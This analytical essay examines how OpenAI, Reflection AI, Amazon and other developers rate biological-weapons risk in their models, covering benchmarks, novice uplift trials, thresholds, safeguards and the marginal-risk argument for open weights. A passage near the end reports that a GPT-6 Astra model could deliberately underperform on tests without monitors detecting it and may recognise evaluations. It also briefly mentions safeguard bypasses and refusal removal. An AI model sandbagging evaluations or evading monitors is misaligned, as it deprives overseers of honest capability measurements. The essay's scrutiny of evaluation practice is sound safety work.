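On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which researches subjects online, operates a web browser and runs code for its user. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier as a model below High, but it decided to treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

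OpenAI rated the agent High because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and the agent was slightly better. It wrote that each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but several together could push a model over the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that five successive models score 40%, 44%, 48%, 52% and 56% on a test of 108 questions. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a developer that compares each model only with the one before could truthfully report "no significant change" at every release. But the last model scores 16 points above the first, a difference that chance would seldom explain, and the developer could end up selling a dangerous model.

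But the argument leaves unclear which model crossed the threshold. If small steps add up, o3 may have crossed it too, but OpenAI did not revise o3's rating. The agent's system card still describes o4-mini, released alongside o3, as "not a High capability model in biology". OpenAI also didn't say how large a total increase would be too much.

### The scores and the human baselines

| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | Compared with earlier models |
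|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above the average | No gain |
| Written ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both | Highest score so far |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two | All models in the same range |

These scores give little reason to change the rating. On the virology questions, even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low a year earlier, beat the human average. The agent led on ProtocolQA only because OpenAI had corrected o3's 43% for answers available online. That correction makes sense for measuring reasoning, but less so if the worry is that a model will find information a novice wouldn't, and finding information was the agent's main new strength.

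OpenAI had more evidence of progress from SecureBio, the outside testing group. Eight SecureBio staff tried a version of ChatGPT agent without refusals and found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that require finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten attempts. If the agent were no better than o3, it would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. But SecureBio picked questions on which a better searcher should do well, so the result is better evidence of the kind of improvement than of its overall size. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too.

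SecureBio's results on two other benchmarks probably understate the agent's ability. During testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out a long search. The agent then scored below o3. A technical fault like this can easily make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with an unrestricted version of the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed like a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with software. The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience. Undergraduates would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent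 made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person's work back by months. The experts worried most about resourceful, persistent novices.

That leaves open whether the agent met the High threshold, which concerns people with basic training. The experts saw the clearest benefit for people with more training, but they did not rule out a benefit for novices.

### A trial of the safeguards

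OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but used it to test the agent's safeguards. Contractors trained in sciences other than biology took two one-hour quizzes about biological threats, one with search engines and one with the protected version of the agent. On one subject, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large, although researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It then tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6, got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. Non-significant results don't usually justify such a conclusion, but these do because the p-values are so close to 1. The opposite test, for an effect *smaller* than 0.6, would give about 0.05 and 0.01.

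A moderate effect remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the first subject runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. OpenAI stated in advance what the trial could detect, which was a clear improvement on the GPT-4 study. But it dropped that qualification when it argued that its safeguards were sufficient, writing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". A third group with the unrestricted model would have tested the High threshold directly.

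### What had changed since o3?

If the scores had barely moved, OpenAI must have had some other reason to rate the agent High but not o3. The model might have become more dangerous in ways the scores did not reflect, OpenAI might have applied the threshold differently, or it might have delayed a High rating until its safeguards were ready.

There is some evidence for a real increase in ability, mostly from SecureBio. But the agent got its skill at long online research from OpenAI's deep research tool, which the company had rated only Medium in February. Stein-Perlman, who analyzed the launch, thought the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. He agreed that the agent might be able to help novices, but argued that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3 either. That model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and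 he noted that OpenAI had never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help.

OpenAI rated both models under the April 2025 framework, so the written threshold was the same, but the burden of proof had changed. OpenAI treated o3 as below High when it judged the model to be close to the threshold, but treated the agent as High when it judged it to be close or slightly past. This change made the company's practice more cautious, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI was loosening its rules to release a product, though it makes the o3 rating look lenient by comparison.

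The timing suggests that the readiness of OpenAI's safeguards influenced the rating. Four weeks before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it was preparing for High-level models and had used the early protections on o3 and other models to improve its automated systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking the safeguards when they were running on o3. It found seven general ways to defeat them that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

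By July, OpenAI had a system that checked all of the agent's traffic. One filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model screened those for answers too dangerous to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, and banned users who seemed to be seeking a weapon.

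Stein-Perlman observed that this was the first OpenAI launch whose safety case relied on safeguards instead of a lack of dangerous ability. He found the safeguards moderately robust, but doubted that they would stop users who kept trying to get past them, or that bans would deter those users. He also could not tell whether OpenAI believed it had met its own High standard for security against theft. He still thought the work was about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than any other developer's.

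The most likely explanation is that the model had improved a little and OpenAI could now rate it High without delaying the launch. Nobody has published the Safety Advisory Group's discussions, so this rests mainly on timing. If this is right, release pressure may have affected when OpenAI acknowledged the danger more than whether it guarded against it, because o3 already had some of the same protections. It would also mean that OpenAI was unsure how to rate o3, its last leading model below High, and chose the lower rating while the safeguards were unfinished.

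### Harder tests, or a moving bar?

OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with a written one for o1. It later added TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 written questions about laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and had not published in that form. OpenAI used both, along with the virology and tacit-knowledge tests, to assess GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

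| Test | Level that suggests High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Written ProtocolQA | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Developers have good reasons to make the tests harder. Written answers are closer than multiple-choice ones to the help a novice would need. Once every model passes a test, developers can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is better. Unpublished procedures make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering or looking up the answer.

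The suspicion that OpenAI shifts its thresholds comes mostly from the human scores it uses for comparison. For ChatGPT agent, it compared the virology result with an average and listed the median expert's score for ProtocolQA. For Astra, it used the 80th percentile for three tests and the experts' consensus for the fourth. Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 45% on ProtocolQA is above the median expert's 42% but below the new threshold of 54%. If OpenAI had used the median as the threshold, Astra would have passed all four tests instead of three. In 2025, OpenAI described the same 54% as the consensus score, but it now calls it the 80th percentile. The two scores could be equal, but more likely one of the labels is wrong.

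Not every change made the tests harder to pass. The comparison score for virology fell from 40% to 31%, probably because of stricter marking. A model now gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, and the average expert does so on 22% of questions. Some baselines are also unreliable. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench and 19 took ProtocolQA, so an 80th percentile depends on a few people's scores.

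Counting refusals as correct affects Astra's tacit knowledge score most, raising it by 27 points. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers out of 60 questions. If OpenAI had excluded those 16, Astra would have scored 86%, still above the threshold. So the pass doesn't depend on assuming that the model knew every answer it withheld, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the rest.

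So far, the harder tests have not lowered a rating. OpenAI kept Astra at High although the model fell short on ProtocolQA. But OpenAI is considering whether to retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench as too easy, and that could lower a rating. Astra passed both, so without them its score would go from three passes out of four to one out of two, with no change in the model. A saturated test can't measure further progress, but OpenAI should still count a model's pass on it.

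### The rating since 2025

OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary High rating in August 2025. Thirteen months later, Astra scored far above experts on virology, but OpenAI still wrote that the model should "precautionarily be treated as High". It added that further laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion. Such studies would be better evidence than written questions, and a large one that found the model gave participants little help could justify a lower rating. Until then, as with Claude Opus 4, the precautionary wording mainly makes the safeguards easier to remove later.

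OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI rates both High in biology. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that their results fell slightly on the High-level tests, while they rose a little overall on the Critical-level tests.

Outside testing supports this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, and did worse than some earlier models on two other knowledge tests. SecureBio had only four days between getting access and delivering its preliminary findings. It reported that an early version, with the external filters off, refused just 2% of the requests in one test of hazardous tasks. In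 response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had already blocked every request.

### Why OpenAI says its models are not Critical

OpenAI relied on specialists from the contractor Signature Science to rule out a Critical rating for ChatGPT agent. The specialists designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create a novel threat, one of the two routes to that rating, and rated none of the results Critical. The model was good at summarizing published work but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing something new and feasible.

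OpenAI ran four automated tests in which GPT-6 Astra predicted the results of biological experiments. Astra missed the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a protein-engineering test, where the threshold was 0.600. It scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 0.45 on a test of how viruses interact with their hosts, where the threshold was 0.75.

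The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI says three of them are difficult to set, and it based those three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. They are for new tests that replaced two older ones. OpenAI says it began working on the new tests before it tested Astra, so it is less likely to have chosen them to suit the model. It does not say whether it set the thresholds before seeing the scores.

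OpenAI argues that a model that is bad at predicting the effect of a small change to a well-known protein probably can't design a new pathogen, because the prediction is a narrower problem. The weak point is the assumption that prediction is always easier than design, and one of the retired tests gives some reason to doubt it. In that test, Astra had to pick the protein that binds to a target from five similar candidates, and it scored 0%. Guessing at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra handled the format, such as naming several proteins or none, more than its knowledge of biology.

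Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its models bound across five targets. A developer that had relied on the 0% would have badly underestimated what these models could do with proteins. However, the retired test used candidates chosen to be hard to tell apart, and designing a useful protein is far from designing a weapon.

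With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science checked whether an unrestricted version would suggest new biological threats. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is relevant evidence, but the testers used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge. The Critical rating concerns help for experts, who would ask much better questions.

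The other route to a Critical rating, in which the model does everything itself, is harder to rule out because OpenAI has no standard for it. An outside company tested GPT-6.2 Astra by having it plan and run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in a simulation, with no human guidance after it started. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so no score on that test could lead to a Critical rating by itself.

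Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he is "not so confident that they don't". He worries that they may recognize tests and deliberately do badly. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI had already found that the earlier model could underperform on purpose without being detected by monitors, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. Nobody has shown that either model did this on a biology test. But OpenAI's argument depends on the models' failures being genuine, and a deliberate failure would look the same.

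OpenAI handled its cybersecurity rating differently. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model. It tightened its internal controls, paused work that did not comply, and released GPT-6 Astra in September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The evidence of danger was much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, so the difference in ratings isn't inconsistent in itself. The release shows that a Critical rating need not keep a model off the market for long, which weakens the commercial motive for avoiding one in biology. But to release a model rated Critical in biology, OpenAI would need safeguards against experts who want to design new threats, and they are harder than novices to distinguish from legitimate scientists.

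## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and Beam

On August 5, 2025, less than three weeks after rating ChatGPT agent High, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI could launch the agent despite its High rating because the agent's filters and monitoring ran on the company's own servers. It could not have launched gpt-oss with a High rating on the same basis. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI acknowledges that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after the release.

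A High rating would therefore probably have kept OpenAI from releasing the weights at all, so the incentive to find a model below the threshold is stronger for an open-weight model than for any hosted product. A developer can instead offer the model only through its own service at first, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. But a company that has promised downloadable weights, or whose business depends on them, gives up a lot by stopping at a middle tier.

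Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one safeguard that might still work after people download a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of the release, found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, so the reduction made no visible difference.

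### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues reasoned that tests of the released version would miss the main danger, since a determined attacker would alter the model. So they trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and gave it extra training in biology and web research. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars. Steven Adler had criticized OpenAI for leaving out this kind of test.

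The worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b beat at least one human reference score on three of five biology tests. It fell short on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the two written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It scored below o3 on all but one of the study's tests that OpenAI ran itself. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even after the extra training.

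This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's rating of o3 as below High, which OpenAI gave without ruling out that o3 could help novices. If that rating was wrong, a slightly weaker model might be High too. On four tests from SecureBio, the worst-case version did about as well as o3 on average.

The ChatGPT agent rating is even harder to reconcile with this one. Relative to experts, the agent had scored much the same as gpt-oss on virology, tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA, yet OpenAI rated the agent High and gpt-oss below High. OpenAI had some grounds for the distinction, because SecureBio had found the agent better than o3 at finding and combining sources. Still, the gap was small, and each model got the rating that allowed OpenAI to release it. Release pressure would produce that pattern, but so would honest ratings of two models that fell on either side of the threshold.

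### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI showed its methods to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they considered urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. As a result, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and introduced TroubleshootingBench.

A reviewer recommended that OpenAI drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. METR (2025) noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so this one test could decide whether a model counted as High. Keeping it made a rating below High easier to defend. But the result for gpt-oss did not depend on ProtocolQA alone, because the TroubleshootingBench results also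 supported a rating below High.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and only part of the sixth, to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it fixed the thresholds before it saw the scores. OpenAI also gave the 54% reference score on ProtocolQA conflicting labels that month, one in the model card and another in the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

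### "No better than the others"

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and answered no. Wallace and colleagues were more precise, saying the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". Their worst-case version was generally the most capable open model they tested, but they had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

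The baseline for judging gpt-oss rose while OpenAI was still testing it. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model, and the worst-case version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. Then two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss. Within weeks, the lead that SecureBio had measured no longer mattered, although gpt-oss was as capable as before. OpenAI was right to include models that anyone could already download, but SecureBio had finished its work by then and did not test the two new ones.

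Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but objected that this does not show it is below the High threshold, since the other models might be above it too. He gave gpt-oss perhaps a 25% chance of counting as High in retrospect, and o3 a 35% chance. He thought the total risk from models this capable mattered more than the difference between them for avoiding a race to the bottom.

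Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release, partly because open models help safety research. He expected the release to save lives in the long run, but he roughly guessed that it would also cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, averaged over possible outcomes. One reader replied that gpt-oss did well on benchmarks but poorly in practice, so the risk was close to zero. Greenblatt conceded that gpt-oss might be less capable than its scores suggested.

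OpenAI had examined the High threshold separately, so his objection does not show that the company made a simple error. But its evidence about that threshold was much weaker than its evidence that similar models were already available.

### Beam

Reflection AI, a New York start-up, unveiled its first open model, Beam, in October 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese ones. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies and billion-dollar agreements for computing power. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, estimates that Reflection was spending roughly $150 million a month on rented computers. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on October 16, a day after Meta released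 a larger open model. A finding that Beam was too dangerous to release would have been very expensive for Reflection, but nothing published shows that this affected the biological-risk tests.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited". Under the company's rules, this means that the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, regardless of what competitors have released. Because Reflection's definition depends on other models, a very dangerous model could still be rated Limited if comparable models were equally dangerous.

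Beam beat the human reference score on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On the one about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the experts' 31%. But the other 12 also beat the experts on that test, and four of them scored within about a point of Beam, so Beam is unremarkable by Reflection's standard. One of the 12 was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released partly because it was little better than the open models available at the time.

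### Twenty novices

Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and no more than undergraduate-level schooling. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, without knowing which. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous pathogen, with only the model for help. An expert marked each plan as pass or fail on 14 points, weighted by importance. Those marks made up 80% of the final score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

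| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the group's average would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero, two with Kimi K3 and one with Beam.

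Reflection disclosed most of these limits. It wrote that the result was not statistically significant, that the trial covered a single pathogen and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Its description of the difference as a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam is cautious enough. But it also concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which the trial cannot support.

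The trial had no group without an AI model, so it could not measure uplift. The person who scored 56 might have scored zero or 50 with only the internet. The trial was also too small to rule out occasional success, which should matter more to a company worried about mass-casualty weapons than how the median participant does. If none of ten people with Beam writes a good plan, the true success rate could still be as high as about 31% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

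Refusals might also explain Beam's lower score. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while most of the other models refused 36% or fewer. Reflection does not say that it removed the refusals for the trial, and its account of the biology tests does not mention a retrained, worst-case version like OpenAI's. If Beam's participants scored low because the model refused their requests, their scores are weak evidence of what someone could do with a copy that no longer refuses.

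Reflection weighed the trial alongside the benchmarks, the refusal tests and the practical obstacles to making a weapon. It concluded that Beam's contribution to the danger was "immaterial" relative to other open models. That comparison is better supported than the claim about uplift, because Beam scored in the middle of the field or lower on most capability tests. Outsiders could not examine the evidence until weeks after the release, when the company could no longer withdraw the model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials, but these are for more capable models.

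### A baseline that keeps rising

The marginal-risk argument is sound for one release considered alone. If an equally capable model is already free to download, an attacker gains almost nothing from a second one, while researchers and businesses may gain a lot. Developers can also check the argument more easily for open models than for hosted ones, because they can download their rivals' models and test them.

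The trouble starts when every developer uses the argument. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task without AI. Eight developers release open models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by 1.5 percentage points over the last. All eight have agreed that an increase of more than 2 points would be material. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Novices who succeed | Added by the latest release | Added by all releases so far |
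|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 2% | None | None |
| After the first | 3.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| After the fourth | 8% | 1.5 points | 6 points |
| After the eighth | 14% | 1.5 points | 12 points |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model added no material risk, even though novices are now seven times as likely to succeed. Better trials of each release would not help much. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to reliably detect the 1.5-point increase from the first developer's model, and about 8,000 to detect the same increase from the eighth's. They could detect the whole 12-point increase with about 80 people per group, but only if they compared the eighth model with no AI.

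*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" effect. The paper found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. It also points out that comparing single models would miss the risk that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than with either one alone.

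Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning when OpenAI released gpt-oss. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". Developers have continued to release open models since. Thinking Machines, another American developer, reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that its Inkling models were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, even with their refusals removed. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". Reflection then included an Inkling model among those it compared with Beam.

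Defenders of these releases reply that refusing to release what others already offer protects no one. They argue that a developer that holds back loses its customers, while the attacker downloads a rival's model. This argument is strong when the two models are equivalent, but test scores alone can't establish that. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to adapt may give more people the same ability. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that ease of use could affect the risk, but they counted only the scores.

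Developers could keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and limit the total increase. In the invented example, a limit of 10 points above the original 2% would block the seventh release. But the seventh developer would then have to withhold its model while six slightly weaker ones stayed online, and doing so would prevent only the last 1.5 points of the increase. Few companies would accept that without an agreement or law that also bound later developers.

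## Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI: decision rules and missing evidence

A limit on how much risk a release may add is useful only if the developer has said how much help is too much. Amazon has published the most explicit answer of any developer. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* set out a rule for deciding when a model's help is "material" and described a trial of the rule on an unnamed frontier model before release.

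### Amazon's trial

Amazon had 527 people plan attacks on paper with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion.) The 139 people who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Amazon divided them into three groups:

- 45 people planned for a day with a search engine, then revised their plans with the model on a second day.
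- 45 people planned for a day with a search engine and then stopped.
- 49 people planned with the model from the start.

Amazon used these groups to measure two kinds of uplift. It measured "generative" uplift, which is help with writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the 49 plans written with the model to the 90 first-day plans written without it. It measured "revisionist" uplift, which is help with improving an existing plan, by comparing the 45 revised plans to the same people's first drafts. At least two scientists and two specialists in how terrorists operate graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

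Amazon counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounts to at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A gain on any single measure is enough, but it has to meet both conditions for both kinds of uplift. The experts in OpenAI's GPT-4 study gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which would have fallen just short of the required size.

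| Type of weapon | Plans written or revised with the model | Share rated expert-level | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

"Expert-level" here means the graders thought the instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Amazon had set 10% as the level of concern, and the model exceeded it for all four types of weapon.

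A model can give expert-level instruction without giving material uplift, because uplift also depends on how well people do without the model. Amazon used the expert rating, which describes how good the help was, only for plans made with the model, so nobody knows how many of the plans made without it would have earned the same rating. The chemical and radiological plans earned it almost equally often, but Amazon found material uplift only for the radiological ones.

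### What "no material uplift" leaves open

Amazon's rule requires proof of danger rather than proof of safety. Suppose the biological plans written with the model had scored 0.6 points higher for accuracy, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (both numbers are invented). The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 1.3. Amazon would report no material uplift, because the gain is smaller than one point and not statistically significant. A developer required to show that the gain was smaller than one point could not do so, because the interval extends to 1.3.

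Readers cannot tell whether the real biology results would pass that stricter test, because Amazon shows effect sizes only in a color-coded chart. There are signs that the model helped somewhat, since Amazon recommends in an appendix, as a low-to-medium priority, finding out why it made the scientific side of chemical, biological and radiological attacks more reliable.

Amazon does not report the trial's statistical power or the number of tests it corrected for. The measures and stages it describes come to 29 outcomes for biology. A comparison of 49 plans with 90 would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations with a correction for 29 tests, or about 0.5 without it. The trial is much more sensitive than OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which needed a gain of about 1.1, but it could still miss a moderate effect.

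The requirement that both kinds of uplift be present is harder to defend. Amazon describes them as "fundamentally different phenomena", and for at least one type of weapon they moved in opposite directions. An attacker needs only one of them. Under the rule as written, a model that helped people write excellent plans from scratch would pass if it didn't help people who already had a draft. Amazon may not have applied the rule that strictly, because it describes the radiological uplift only as generative. If there was no revisionist uplift, Amazon was more cautious than its rule required.

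The 10% requirement also works badly when the probabilities are small. The scientists gave the biological plans made with the model a 7% chance, on average, of leading to the release of a weapon. Even if they had given the other plans no chance, the gain would have been 7 percentage points, less than the 10 that Amazon required. A tenfold increase from 0.7% to 7% would also have fallen short. Anthropic's fivefold cut-off had the opposite problem, since people without the model already scored too well for anyone to reach it. A developer that measures both rare and common outcomes therefore needs a ratio cut-off for the rare ones and a difference cut-off for the common ones.

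Amazon also tested whether people with the model could reliably carry out an attack. It based its thresholds on how often real plots had succeeded. For biology, the thresholds were a 26% chance of releasing a weapon and a 4% chance of causing mass casualties.

| Biological plans made with the model | Scientists' estimate | Terrorism specialists' estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of releasing a weapon | 7% | 25% | 26% |
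| Chance of mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

Amazon used the lower estimate each time, so its model passed on biology. The two estimates for mass casualties average about 11%, nearly three times the threshold. One argument for the lower figure is that an attack fails if the science fails, however good the logistics are. But the lower estimate is not a safe upper limit on the danger when two panels differ by a factor of seven.

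Other choices made the trial more likely to find danger. The comparison group had a search engine but no rival AI model, so help that competitors' models already offered could still count as uplift. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist figure includes any gain from four more hours of work.

Amazon may have missed some uplift for two other reasons. It does not make clear whether people with the model could also search the internet, as a real attacker could. It also excluded anyone with a relevant degree, arguing that their existing skill would inflate the result. Random assignment would have solved that problem by making the two groups equally skilled on average. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, so Amazon may have excluded the people whom a model helps most.

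### Why a rule in advance still helps

Amazon says it defined its criteria before collecting the data, to prevent "post-hoc rationalization". It did not register them publicly, so outsiders have to trust it on the timing. But a written rule prevents the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's GPT-4 study. It also lets critics argue about the rule itself, and most of the objections above are possible only because Amazon published exactly how it reached its verdict.

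The rule also led Amazon to act on the radiological result. It trained the model to resist the requests that had produced the uplift and updated its content filters. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a repeat test, but gives no figures. If Amazon had wanted only permission to release, it would have had little reason to write a rule that its own model could fail.

### How little some developers publish

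Most other developers publish too little about their tests for outsiders to examine their decision rules. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted the biological evaluations that eight companies had described. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were less comprehensive than Anthropic's ten tests of Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI's four tests of o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise listed none for DeepSeek's R1 that July.

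The number of published tests shows which companies gave outsiders something to check, but it is a poor measure of quality, and the companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, so Google depended most on the kind of test that models were already beating.

That summer, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report their chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers would give basic facts, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and how well human experts do, and state which results would have changed their conclusion. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could meet all of it while using a poor test.

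*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single report came close to that. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

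None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said specifically what evidence would have changed its conclusion. All three reviewers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that marking a report against it takes judgement. They asked each company's safety team to challenge the marks before publishing them.

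Two of their examples show how an omission can change what readers conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the rest. (The comparison somewhat flatters Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.)

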